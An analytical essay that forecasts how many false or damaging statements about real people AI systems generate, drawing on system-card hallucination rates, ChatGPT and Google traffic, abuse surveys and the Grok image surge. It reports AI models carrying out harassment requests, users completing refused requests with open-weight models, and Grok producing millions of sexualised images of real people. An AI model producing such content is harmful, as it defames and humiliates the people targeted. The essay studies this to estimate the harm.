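Claude Fable 5.2 has more than twice the hallucination rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku but gives about half as many wrong answers, on a harder set of questions. Haiku has a low rate because it declines many questions it can't answer, while Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly and guesses more often at the rest. The lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis lists on the current version is 4%, for a model in Google's Gemini 4 family. Whatever its accuracy, that model gave wrong answers to at most 4% of the questions. The choice of model alone can therefore change a forecast by a factor of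 three or more.

### Error rates on real ChatGPT traffic

AA-Omniscience uses questions that are meant to be hard for experts, and it gives models nothing to look up. People mostly ask chatbots easier things, often with web search switched on. A system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, sometimes includes error rates for this kind of use. The card that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025 gives figures for real ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled:

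| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking version | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5, main version | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of the AA-Omniscience questions but made a major error in only about 5% of responses to ordinary traffic when it reasoned before answering. The rates differ because the questions in ordinary traffic were easier, GPT-5 had access to the web when answering them, and the two measurements used different standards for what counts as an error.

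The card also shows why a forecast must distinguish the share of claims that are wrong from the share of responses that contain a wrong claim. The thinking version of GPT-5 made about 7.2 correct claims per response, out of roughly 7.5. If the 4.5% that were wrong had been spread randomly across responses, around 29% of responses would have contained at least one. Only 4.8% contained a major one, so most of the wrong claims must have been minor or clustered in the same responses. The share of responses is more useful for counting victims, because five false claims about one person in one answer still harm one person.

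Results for the same model also vary between tests. The website Aigazine reported figures from OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2, based on prompts that resemble ChatGPT conversations. In that test, GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong, about a quarter of the earlier figure, but 7.3% of its responses had a major error, about 1.5 times the earlier figure. GPT-5.2 Thinking did somewhat better, with 0.8% of claims wrong and major errors in 5.8% of responses. Changing the prompts or the grading can evidently affect error rates more than changing the model.

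OpenAI's newer cards, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), are less useful for this purpose because they report tests on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. These cases are unusually difficult, and OpenAI warns in the Astra card against treating the results as error rates in normal use. The cards do suggest that errors are becoming less frequent, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

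OpenAI also gave a hallucination rate for Astra in its launch announcement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that the rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% the next day. OpenAI explained that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and set-up. That much variation is tolerable when comparing two models, but it would halve or double a forecast based on this rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about this test and omits even the number of questions.

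For ordinary chatbot use with web search, a forecaster could reasonably start from the 2025 figures, in which roughly 5% to 12% of responses had a major error. Current models probably do better on the same questions, but questions about private people are probably harder than average, and no measurement shows which effect is larger. It would be safer to use one rate for well-documented people and a higher one for everyone else, and to label both as assumptions.

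### Tests about people

OpenAI used to report results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people with publicly available answers. The best-known results, from 2025, were for its o3 and o4-mini models. Candid.Technology reported that o3 made more claims than the models OpenAI compared it with, and so made more false claims as well as more correct ones. A score on such a test therefore depends partly on how many claims a model makes. A system that writes a full biography can make many more errors about someone than one that gives a single date.

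The hallucination sections of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards no longer include PersonQA, and even current results would be only a partial guide. Answers can be graded only against publicly available information, so the test favours people with a public record and would rarely cover someone like a dentist with one web page. The more recent scientist test by Hu and colleagues measures confusion between two known people, but it leaves out the free-form answers in which most false accusations would appear.

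### False and damaging

All of the rates so far count false claims, most of which harm nobody. A wrong birthday or dissertation title is an error about a person, but no employer would reject an applicant because of it. The rate for confabulated statements that matter to this forecast is a product of two factors:

**rate = share of texts with a false claim about a person × share of those texts in which a false claim is damaging**

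There appears to be no direct measurement of the second factor. The closest published number is in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), which puts "ethical violations" at 6% of hallucinations "in some analyses". That category includes the false bribery accusation against an Australian mayor, but also invented court decisions and wrong information about refunds that an airline chatbot gave a customer. The 6% is also a share of hallucinations on all subjects, while the forecast needs a share of false statements about people. It could be too high or too low, so the factor has to be assumed.

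A single assumed value can hide where the harm comes from. In this invented example, every number is an assumption:

An AI system writes a million texts about people. In 950,000 of them, the user wants routine facts, such as where someone works. A false claim appears in 4% of these texts, and 0.1% of those with a false claim are damaging. In the other 50,000, the user asks about someone's reputation, such as past lawsuits or complaints. A false claim appears in 10% of these texts, and 30% of those with a false claim are damaging.

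The routine texts include 38,000 false ones, but only 38 of those are damaging. The texts about reputation include 5,000 false ones, of which 1,500 are damaging. Overall, 3.6% of the false texts are damaging, and 98% of the damaging ones are about reputation, although such texts make up only a twentieth of the total. If background checks became twice as common, the number of damaging statements would almost double, while the overall rate of false claims would hardly change. A forecaster should therefore estimate how many users ask about reputation separately from how many ask about people in general.

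Companies could measure the missing factor with a method they already use. For its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and automatically labelled the results for unwanted behaviour. When OpenAI checked the method on an older model, the simulated rates for one set of behaviours typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5. One label was for fabricated facts. OpenAI calls their overall rate "very low" but adds that the automatic judge is less precise for this label.

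Labeling texts to measure how often they make false and damaging claims about real people would require a large sample and some human checking. If we assume that 5% of texts about people contain a false claim and that 1% of those are damaging, one text in 2,000 contains a false and damaging claim. A sample of 40,000 texts about people would contain about 20 such cases, enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about 1.5.

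## From query traffic to a number of false statements

For confabulated statements, the product of exposure and rate expands into a chain of four factors:

**damaging statements = queries × share about a real person × share of those answered falsely × share of the false answers that are damaging**

Each share applies only to what the previous step left over. The third factor is therefore the error rate for answers about people, which may differ from the rate for all answers. Here is the chain for ChatGPT, with assumed values for all three shares:

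> 2.6 billion messages a day × 1% × 5% × 1% = 13,000 damaging false statements a day

Each day, 26 million of the messages concern a real person, 1.3 million of those get a false answer, and 13,000 of the false answers could damage someone. That is about 4.7 million potentially damaging statements a year, though the number of people they concern may be smaller.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
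| Messages a day | 2.6 billion | Measured: OpenAI counted them in June 2025 |
| Share about a real person | 1% | Assumed |
| Share answered falsely | 5% | Assumed, but close to a rate OpenAI measured for answers on all subjects |
| Share of false answers that are damaging | 1% | Assumed |

Only the first factor is a measurement, so the 13,000 is an illustration, and a realistic range around it is very wide. An error in any factor changes the result by the same proportion. If 3% of messages concern a real person instead of 1%, the result is 39,000.

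### ChatGPT messages

The figure of 2.6 billion messages a day comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers and co-authors. It reports that daily messages rose 5.8-fold in a year, from 451 million in late June 2024 to 2,627 million. Both numbers are seven-day averages based on full counts of messages on the plans that individuals use. They exclude business and university accounts, other companies' products that run on OpenAI's models, and queries that agents send.

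OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer total. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* (2026), a marketing company's running list, still gives 2.5 billion messages a day as the latest official figure. OpenAI's 2026 releases mostly describe who uses ChatGPT and for what. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, gives the mix of topics and ranks countries by messages per person.

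A forecaster can estimate current traffic from the number of users, which OpenAI announces. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025. It passed 1 billion in August 2026 and reached 1.2 billion by late September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Chatterji and colleagues' figures for July 2025 work out to 3.7 messages per weekly user per day. If that average has not changed, 1.2 billion users send about 4.4 billion messages a day.

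The average number of messages per user may well have risen. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. That figure follows individual users over time, and new users pull the overall average down. But if the average for all users had also risen by 50%, traffic would now be 6.6 billion messages a day. With the same assumed shares as before, that would mean 22,000 damaging statements a day for the lower estimate and 33,000 for the higher one.

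### The share about real people

None of OpenAI's usage releases appears to give the share of messages about named people. The closest figure is for "Seeking Information", a broader topic that covers questions about people along with current events, products and recipes. It grew from 14% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues estimated these shares by picking one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. A language model assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and the researchers combined the categories into seven topics.

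The assumed 1% would hold if one in 24 of these information-seeking messages concerned a real person and no other messages did. That looks low. People also appear in "Writing", which made up another 24% of messages in July 2025 and includes emails and other personal communication. One of the paper's sample prompts asks ChatGPT to rewrite a complaint to a human resources department, which would normally be about somebody. The user supplies most of the facts in such cases, so the model has less to invent. The right share for this chain is probably above 1%, but the study doesn't show how far above.

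The share may also be rising. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer version of ChatGPT, said in November 2026 that over the past year users had moved into new topics that need up-to-date information. He gave no number, but *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that his first example was looking up a person.

OpenAI could probably estimate easily how many messages name a person. Before its researchers classify messages, a tool called Privacy Filter removes personal information. Counting the messages from which the tool removes a name would give a first estimate, although the count would include messages in which users mention their own names and might miss messages that name celebrities.

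### AI search

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day. Fry said that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" now number about a fifth of Google's, which would be 2.7 billion a day. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that Fry did not say which Google figure, period or region he was using. It also cites lower outside estimates, 12% from the search-data company Ahrefs and 7.5% from its competitor seoClarity. Those would mean 1.6 billion and 1 billion queries a day, although the Ahrefs estimate uses data from mid-2025.

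Fry's count of every question for which ChatGPT searches the web is hard to reconcile with a measurement by the analytics firm Similarweb. Similarweb found that only 6.8% of US desktop queries to ChatGPT in May 2026 produced an answer with cited sources, according to Shopifreaks' *Google's AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches* (2026). If every web search led to a cited answer, and the US desktop share held everywhere, 2.7 billion searches would imply about 40 billion messages a day, or 33 per weekly user, which is nine times the 2025 average. The two figures must measure different things. This matters for the third factor in the chain, because ChatGPT's best published error rates come from tests with web search on.

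Google's AI summaries, which it calls AI Overviews, may produce more text about people than ChatGPT does. How many depends on how often a search triggers one, and the estimates vary widely:

- 21% of search terms, according to Ahrefs data from late 2025 and early 2026, which Tamara (2026) summarised for the marketing agency Momentic
- 43% of searches according to Similarweb, or 48% according to the marketing software company Semrush, both from Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026)
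- 87% of searches in Peec AI's *How often Google AI Overviews appears*, a count based on 500,000 prompts in April 2026

If 43% of searches show an AI summary, Google shows about 5.9 billion summaries a day. With the same assumed shares as in the ChatGPT example, about 29,000 of them would contain a damaging false statement about someone.

Searches for people may trigger summaries less often than the average search. In the Ahrefs data, summaries appeared for 9.5% of one-word searches but 46.4% of searches with seven or more words. Peec AI found the same pattern with higher rates, 64.6% for two-word searches and 89.1% for searches of 11 to 15 words. Someone who types only a dentist's name is therefore less likely to get a summary than someone who types "has this dentist ever been sued by a patient". A false answer to the longer search would also do more damage, so the share of searches that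 get a summary is linked to the share of false answers that are harmful. Using one average for each share will probably understate the number of harmful statements.

Google has other AI products whose traffic is even less clear. Visits to AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, rose from 126 million in June 2025 to 279 million in May 2026, according to Shopifreaks. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports 1 billion users for the Gemini app, but a user count alone doesn't show how many questions people ask.

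### The New York Times calculation

The New York Times published the best-known calculation of this kind in April 2026, and The Star reprinted the article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* At the newspaper's request, the AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches with questions from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge that OpenAI created. It did this in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. Google's AI summaries were right 85% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second.

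The Times combined the result with Google's search volume and concluded that AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce:

> 5 trillion searches a year ÷ 8,760 hours = 571 million searches an hour
> 571 million × 9% = 51 million wrong answers an hour

This calculation assumes that every search shows a summary. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz) raises this objection, and *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) recalculates the number assuming that half of all searches do. The result is 225 billion wrong summaries a year, or 616 million a day, which is about 26 million an hour. Using Similarweb's figure of 43% gives 22 million an hour, and using Ahrefs' figure of 21% gives about 11 million. The Times overstated the number by a factor of roughly two,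 but the corrected number is still in the tens of millions an hour.

It also assumes that SimpleQA questions resemble what people type into Google, which is harder to defend. Ortiz explains that each question had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, and had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. The test therefore leaves out questions that both older models answered correctly. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI designed SimpleQA for models without internet access.

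No one outside Google knows the error rate on ordinary searches. If it were 1%, and 43% of searches showed a summary, there would be about 2.5 million wrong answers an hour. The choice of questions could thus change the result far more than the number of summaries. But SimpleQA questions have answers that someone found on the web, while the web may have no answer to a question about a private person, so 9% isn't necessarily too high for the searches that matter here.

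Google's main objection was that the test doesn't reflect real searches. Its spokesperson also complained that SimpleQA is full of errors and that Oumi used one AI model to grade another. Both are real weaknesses, because a correct summary counts as an error if the answer key is wrong, and an AI grader can make mistakes in either direction. The Decoder also notes that two identical searches seconds apart can produce different summaries, so a second run of the test would not give exactly the same result. Sample size is less of a concern, because with 4,326 questions, chance alone would move the 91% by less than a percentage point either way.

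Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point about unrepresentative questions was "somewhat valid". He defended Oumi's method of typing questions into the normal search page, because Google gives researchers no better way to test its summaries. Google could settle much of the argument by publishing error rates for a random sample of its own searches. So far it has published a test in which Gemini 3, without the search engine, was wrong 28% of the time. Google says AI Overviews do better because they draw on search results.

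The larger problem for a forecast of harmful statements is that the Times counted errors of every kind. Several of its examples involve people. According to one summary, there were no credible reports that the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, but a news article about his death appeared directly below it. According to another, there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entering the Classical Music Hall of Fame, though it linked to the page that listed him. Neither error would get anyone fired. To estimate how many of the 22 million wrong summaries an hour are damaging, a forecaster still needs to know what share are about people and what share of those do damage. If each share is 1%, there are about 2,200 damaging summaries an hour, or 53,000 a day. This is higher than the earlier 29,000 only because it uses Oumi's 9% error rate instead of 5%.

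### Growth against accuracy

The number of errors stays the same when the growth in traffic and the fall in the error rate cancel out:

**break-even error rate = old error rate ÷ growth in traffic**

If traffic doubles, the error rate has to halve for the number of errors to stay the same. If the rate falls by less than half, the number of errors rises even though the models have improved.

ChatGPT's traffic grew 5.8-fold between June 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI's tests found a major factual error in 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses, so that rate would have had to fall to about 3.5% to keep the number of responses with major errors from rising. The rate was 11.6% for the main version of GPT-5 and 4.8% for the thinking version. At the higher traffic, the main version would produce 3.3 times as many responses with major errors as before, and the thinking version about 1.4 times as many.

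This comparison makes the simplifying assumption that GPT-4o answered every message in June 2024 and GPT-5 answered every message a year later, although GPT-5 only came out in August 2025. But even the better version of GPT-5 falls short, so no mix of the two would have reversed the result.

Information-seeking messages, which include questions about people, grew faster than total messages. Applying Chatterji and colleagues' shares to the daily totals gives about 63 million information-seeking messages a day in mid-2024 and 630 million in mid-2025.

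| What grew | Growth | Error rate, before and after | Break-even rate | Change in number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ChatGPT messages, GPT-5 main | 5.8× | 20.6% to 11.6% | 3.5% | 3.3× |
| All ChatGPT messages, GPT-5 thinking | 5.8× | 20.6% to 4.8% | 3.5% | 1.4× |
| Information-seeking messages, GPT-5 thinking | 10× | 20.6% to 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3× |
| Google searches with an AI summary | 2.9× | 15% to 9% | 5.2% | 1.7× |

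The last row uses Similarweb's finding that the share of searches with a summary rose from 15% to 43% in a year. Oumi's two error rates are only four months apart, so the periods don't match, and Google's models may have improved further in the rest of the year. The row also leaves out growth in the number of searches. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that queries were growing at the fastest rate in five years, but he gave no figure.

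ChatGPT's growth has slowed since 2025. The number of weekly users doubled from almost 350 million to 700 million in the eight months to July 2025, then took about 14 months to grow 1.7 times, to 1.2 billion. OpenAI had hoped to have a billion users by the end of 2025, but The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that it was only approaching that number in mid-2026. In early December OpenAI again gave the figure as more than 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. The "last two months" of rapid growth that Fry described in November may therefore have ended in September.

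If there are 1.7 times as many users and each sends as many messages as before, the error rate would have to fall by about 42% from its mid-2025 level to keep the number of false statements the same. If each user also sends 50% more messages, it would have to fall by about 61%. The change from GPT-4o to the main version of GPT-5 cut major errors by 44%, and the change to the thinking version cut them by 77%. Another 44% cut would be just enough in the first case and too little in the second. The later change from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking cut major errors by only about a fifth, and OpenAI's newer system cards give no comparable rate.

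ChatGPT is therefore probably much closer to break-even than it was in 2025, and its total number of factual errors may already be falling. Damaging statements about people can still increase while total errors decline, if users ask about people more often or ask more questions about their reputations. Suppose that in one year traffic grows by 50%, the error rate halves, and the share of messages about people rises from 1% to 1.5%. Total errors then fall by a quarter, but false answers about people increase by about an eighth.

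The share of Google searches that show a summary can rise from 43% to at most 100%, a factor of 2.3. If Peec AI's figure of 87% is closer to the truth, the share can grow by a factor of only about 1.15, and the number of wrong summaries will soon depend mainly on how fast searches grow and how quickly Google's models improve.

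## Attacks that people order: how many users and how many statements each

The chain for instructed attacks starts from the number of users instead of the number of queries:

**instructed attacks = users × share who want to attack someone × attempts each × share of attempts the system carries out × statements per successful attempt**

All five factors have to cover the same period, such as a year. An attempt is a single request, so a user who rewords a refused request has made two attempts. The share that the system carries out is the rate from the basic identity, and the other four factors together give the exposure. Here is the chain with an assumed value for each factor:

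> 1 billion users × 0.1% × 4 attempts a year × 50% × 2 statements = 4 million statements a year

A million people make 4 million attempts, half of the attempts succeed, and each success yields two statements. Companies regularly publish only the first of these numbers. For the others, forecasters have to rely on surveys about online abuse, an estimate from OpenAI, and studies of AI-made images, which are easier to count than written attacks.

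### How many people attack others online

Surveys give very different answers depending on the behaviour they ask about. *Technology-facilitated abuse*, by ANROWS, an Australian research organisation on violence against women, asked more than 4,500 adults about such abuse over their whole lives. Verasight's *72% of Americans did not tease anyone online in the past year* covers teasing, which is much milder. Two other surveys asked about sexual deepfakes, which are realistic sexual images, videos or recordings of a person, made or altered with AI. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, describes one with over 7,000 respondents. British police commissioned the other, of 1,700 people, and DIGIT reported the results.

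| Behaviour | Share who admit it |
|---|---|
| Any abuse through technology, ever (Australia) | 23% |
| Harassing behaviour, ever (Australia) | 8.1% |
| Emotional abuse and threats, ever (Australia) | 6.0% |
| Teasing someone online, past year (US) | 28% |
| Making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes (Australia, UK, US) | 3.2% |
| Making a sexual deepfake of someone they know (UK) | 1.7% |

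The 1.7% comes from the British survey, in which 5% of respondents had made a deepfake of any kind and 34% of those had made a sexual one of someone they knew. That last group was only about 29 people, so the true share could be anywhere between about 1.1% and 2.5% from sampling error alone.

The Australian figure of 23% is far too high for this chain. Most of it comes from monitoring or controlling someone, which 19.4% admitted and which need not involve a statement about anybody. Harassment and emotional abuse are more relevant, but the survey asked about people's whole lives, so the share in any one year must be lower.

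People also under-report what they have done. In the same survey, 26.7% said they had suffered harassing behaviour and 30.6% said they had suffered emotional abuse and threats. Victims therefore outnumber admitted perpetrators by about three to one for harassment and five to one for emotional abuse. Either many perpetrators keep quiet or some have several victims. Hidden perpetrators raise the second factor and repeat offenders raise the third. The total depends only on the product, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which explanation is right.

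People differ greatly in how many attempts they make, which an average doesn't show. In the Verasight survey, 1.5% of adults teased someone online every day or almost every day, while another 26.7% did so less often. If the first group did it 300 times a year and the second ten times (both assumed), the 1.5% would account for about 63% of all the teasing. Harmful posts seem to follow a similar pattern. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) found in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* that the 1,090 Americans they studied greatly overestimated how many users post it. According to PsyPost's *Americans systematically overestimate how many social media users contribute to harmful online*, the researchers concluded that a small, prolific group produces most of the harmful content, though they looked at only two behaviours on two platforms.

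The same holds for AI-made sexual images. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users post a photograph of someone and ask others to turn it into sexual material. They identified 24,105 such images and videos from 41 days in early 2026. About a fifth came from 61 named accounts, one of which posted 780, or 19 a day. About 91% of the board's posts were anonymous, so other producers may be just as active but impossible to identify.

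It seems defensible to assume that between 0.1% and 1% of users write an attack on someone with AI's help each year, but no survey has measured this directly. It would also be better to give casual and prolific attackers separate values for every factor after the first, because they probably react differently when a system refuses.

### What ChatGPT's traffic suggests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially violate OpenAI's harassment policy. This estimate doesn't rely on the surveys. It comes from the same kind of test on rewritten ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI later ran for GPT-5.6. At the mid-2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, that rate would mean about 1.5 million potentially violating answers a day.

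The number of instructed attacks must be much smaller. The estimate excludes the effect of OpenAI's other safeguards, which the company expects to stop some of these answers. Harassing text may also be aimed at the user or a fictional character, and presumably much of it is never shared outside the chat. Assuming that one in ten of these answers attack a real third person and one in ten of those reach someone other than the user, about 15,000 a day would remain. OpenAI calls the method experimental and warns that its biases are sometimes significant. The conversations also came only from users of one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

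The 0.056% is also the product of two unknowns, the share of turns in which a user asks for harassment and the share of those requests that the model carries out. Users ask in 0.28% of turns if the model carries out 20% of the requests, and in 2.8% of turns if it carries out 2%. A forecaster can estimate current volume from the product alone, but not how much that volume would fall if the model refused more of these requests.

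OpenAI's difficult test prompts provide a little more evidence on refusals. GPT-5.5 stayed within the harassment policy on 82.2% of them, compared with 70.6% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Harassment was GPT-5.5's lowest score among nine categories of forbidden content. OpenAI built the test from cases that its earlier models had handled badly, so the failure rate of about 18% is weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary requests. The trend is hard to follow further because the table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, has no row for harassment.

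AI companies also publish reports about accounts they have banned for misuse. These reports usually describe selected operations in detail. A forecaster can learn from them what kinds of attack occur, but not what share of users attempt one.

### Refusals when other models are available

A refusal prevents an attack only if the user then gives up. Let *c* be the share of attempts that the first system carries out, and *m* the share of refused attempts that users go on to complete with another system. Then

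**share of attempts that succeed somewhere = c + (1 − c) × m**

Suppose the first system carries out 10% of attempts. If 5% of refused attempts succeed elsewhere, 14.5% of all attempts succeed. If 80% of refused attempts succeed elsewhere, the total is 82%, and it would still be 80% if the first system refused every attempt.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, make a high value of *m* possible. Their developers can't see the requests or withdraw the model. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Even a much longer lag would make little difference to smears, since chatbots could already write twenty nasty reviews in 2023.

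Committed attackers do use open models. On the 4chan board, more than 40% of the images came from the open Stable Diffusion family, and about two thirds of the videos came from Wan, an open video model. Users also shared versions trained further to produce sexual material. Almost all of these came through a single archive, and 63% of the models in it had disappeared from their original site at least once. Cui and colleagues conclude that websites should focus on preventing such models from being published, because deleting them afterwards rarely works.

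That board attracts people who already know what they want, so its users are a poor guide to how someone who is angry for an evening would behave. Installing a model takes time and suitable hardware, and many casual users would probably give up after the first refusal. *m* could be close to one for the board's users and close to zero for casual users.

### Whether the number of attackers limits the total

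It is tempting to assume that malicious people put a ceiling on this source. AI may write faster, but it doesn't obviously give more people a reason to ruin a neighbour's reputation. The number of attackers does limit the number of people who order attacks. It limits the number of statements only if each attacker's output stays roughly constant, and automation changes exactly that. In this example, every number is an assumption:

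> A million people each try to attack someone four times a year, and the system carries out half of these attempts. In the first year, each successful attempt produces two statements, for a total of 4 million. In the second year, the same million people use agents that write and post 20 statements per successful attempt, for a total of 40 million that year.

The number of attackers hasn't changed, but there are ten times as many statements. To get back to 4 million, the system would have to carry out 5% of attempts instead of 50%.

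The number of victims may not have changed. If every attacker has one target and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, about 94% of attackers succeed at least once, so roughly 940,000 people are attacked in either year. The number of readers may also have risen less than tenfold, because twenty reviews of the same dentist mostly reach the same patients. The ceiling is therefore much more plausible for people harmed than for statements generated.

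Output per attacker also has limits of its own:

**statements per attacker = the smallest of (number wanted, number the attacker can produce, number that platforms let through)**

Suppose a man wants to post 20 false reviews of his former business partner. He would tire after writing five by hand, and the review site would block his accounts after ten. He posts five reviews without AI and ten with a chatbot, even if the chatbot becomes ten times faster. Automation raises the number he can write, but further improvements have no effect once that number exceeds either the number he wants to post or the number the site accepts.

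The ceiling should hold best where motives are narrow and posting is hard. About 48% of the Australians who admitted abuse said their most recent victim was a current or former partner. A person with one such target may be satisfied after a few messages. Someone paid per post, or a group that wants to drive a politician out of office, has no such reason to stop, so the limit has to come from money or access to platforms.

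Producers on the 4chan board could not keep up with demand. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests, of which only 22.6% received a matching image or video in the same thread. If a machine had answered every request, 4.4 times as many would have succeeded, with no new people asking. Production is also getting faster. One guide that circulated on the board explains how to cut the time for a video from 50 minutes to five on ordinary hardware, which lets one person make ten times as many.

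Supply also seemed to attract demand there, since requests peaked when the most productive account opened new threads. The peaks alone don't prove that the producer created the demand, because people who already wanted an image may have waited for someone able to make it. Seventeen of the 61 named producers also shared practical advice that could help others start.

Cheaper tools may also create new attackers. In NPCC's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), the release that accompanied the British survey, almost one in six people said they had made a deepfake of some kind or would make one in future. Since 5% had already made one, about one in nine had not but could imagine doing so. Many of them presumably had jokes in mind, because the question included humorous and political deepfakes.

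Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* reports on a survey of 1,314 American teenagers, in which nearly one in five had made sexualised AI images or knew someone who had. This suggests some teenagers make such images, but it is hard to estimate how many. The share who made them could be far smaller than one in five, because a whole school may know about one pupil. Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* (2025) describes interviews in which male perpetrators pointed to how easy the images were to create with AI. They were also shifting blame away from themselves, so their explanation deserves some suspicion.

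None of this shows how many of these people would have harassed someone even without AI. People were willing to harass others before chatbots. In a 2014 YouGov poll, 28% of Americans admitted to malicious online activity towards a stranger, and Matias points out that people have long used bots for harassment.

Cyberattacks are a useful analogy for how demand for harmful statements might respond to cheaper tools. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise", starting in September, in attacks by people using AI agents. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. The response for harmful statements may well be weaker,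 because hackers can often make money from a successful attack and few people can make money from a smear.

### The surge in Grok images

The largest measured surge involves images. Forecasters should count these separately from verbal claims, because a fake picture can humiliate someone without containing any claim.

In December 2025, xAI began letting users of the social network X ask its chatbot Grok to edit a photograph in a public reply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

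The New York Times estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41% of the total. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that researches online abuse, estimated about 3 million sexualised images of men, women or children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the centre classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised and applied that 65% to a total of 4.6 million. The arithmetic is right, and with such a large sample, chance would change the estimate by only about 30,000 images.

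The definition matters much more. The centre counted anyone shown in underwear or swimwear, in a sexual position, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. Neither estimate excluded pictures of people who had consented, so the 3 million includes an unknown number that nobody would call an attack. The centre's count also covered eleven days, two more than the Times's.

The published estimates don't include the number of accounts behind the requests, so we can't tell how much of the surge came from new attackers and how much from more requests per attacker. But the number of people with a grudge is very unlikely to have grown 14-fold in a week. The tool had become free, easy to use and briefly fashionable. Before that, the effort required and a lack of awareness had evidently limited requests far more than any shortage of willing people.

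On 8 January, X limited image creation to users who paid for certain features, and Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. X later announced that Grok's public account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Users could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app or on its website, and some probably did, but nobody could count those images. Still, the fall in public images suggests that a small fee stops many casual users.

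The restrictions did not end the abuse. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok generated an image in roughly 50,000 of them. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing a sexualised image of a real person made without consent, and after human annotation the estimate fell to about 1,500, or 3% of the conversations with images. Comparing this 3% with the earlier 65% would greatly exaggerate the effect of the restrictions, because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition.

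Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets, and 85.9% of the conversations with such an image had a single target. Fontana and colleagues also explain why this setting produces unusually many of these images. Someone who wanted one used to need a suitable tool, a photograph, a private place to generate the image, and a separate site to publish it on. On X, the photograph is often already there, and Grok's reply is itself a public post. Every successful request therefore has a potential audience, whereas a smear written in a private chat has none until the user posts it.

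### AI-made campaign ads

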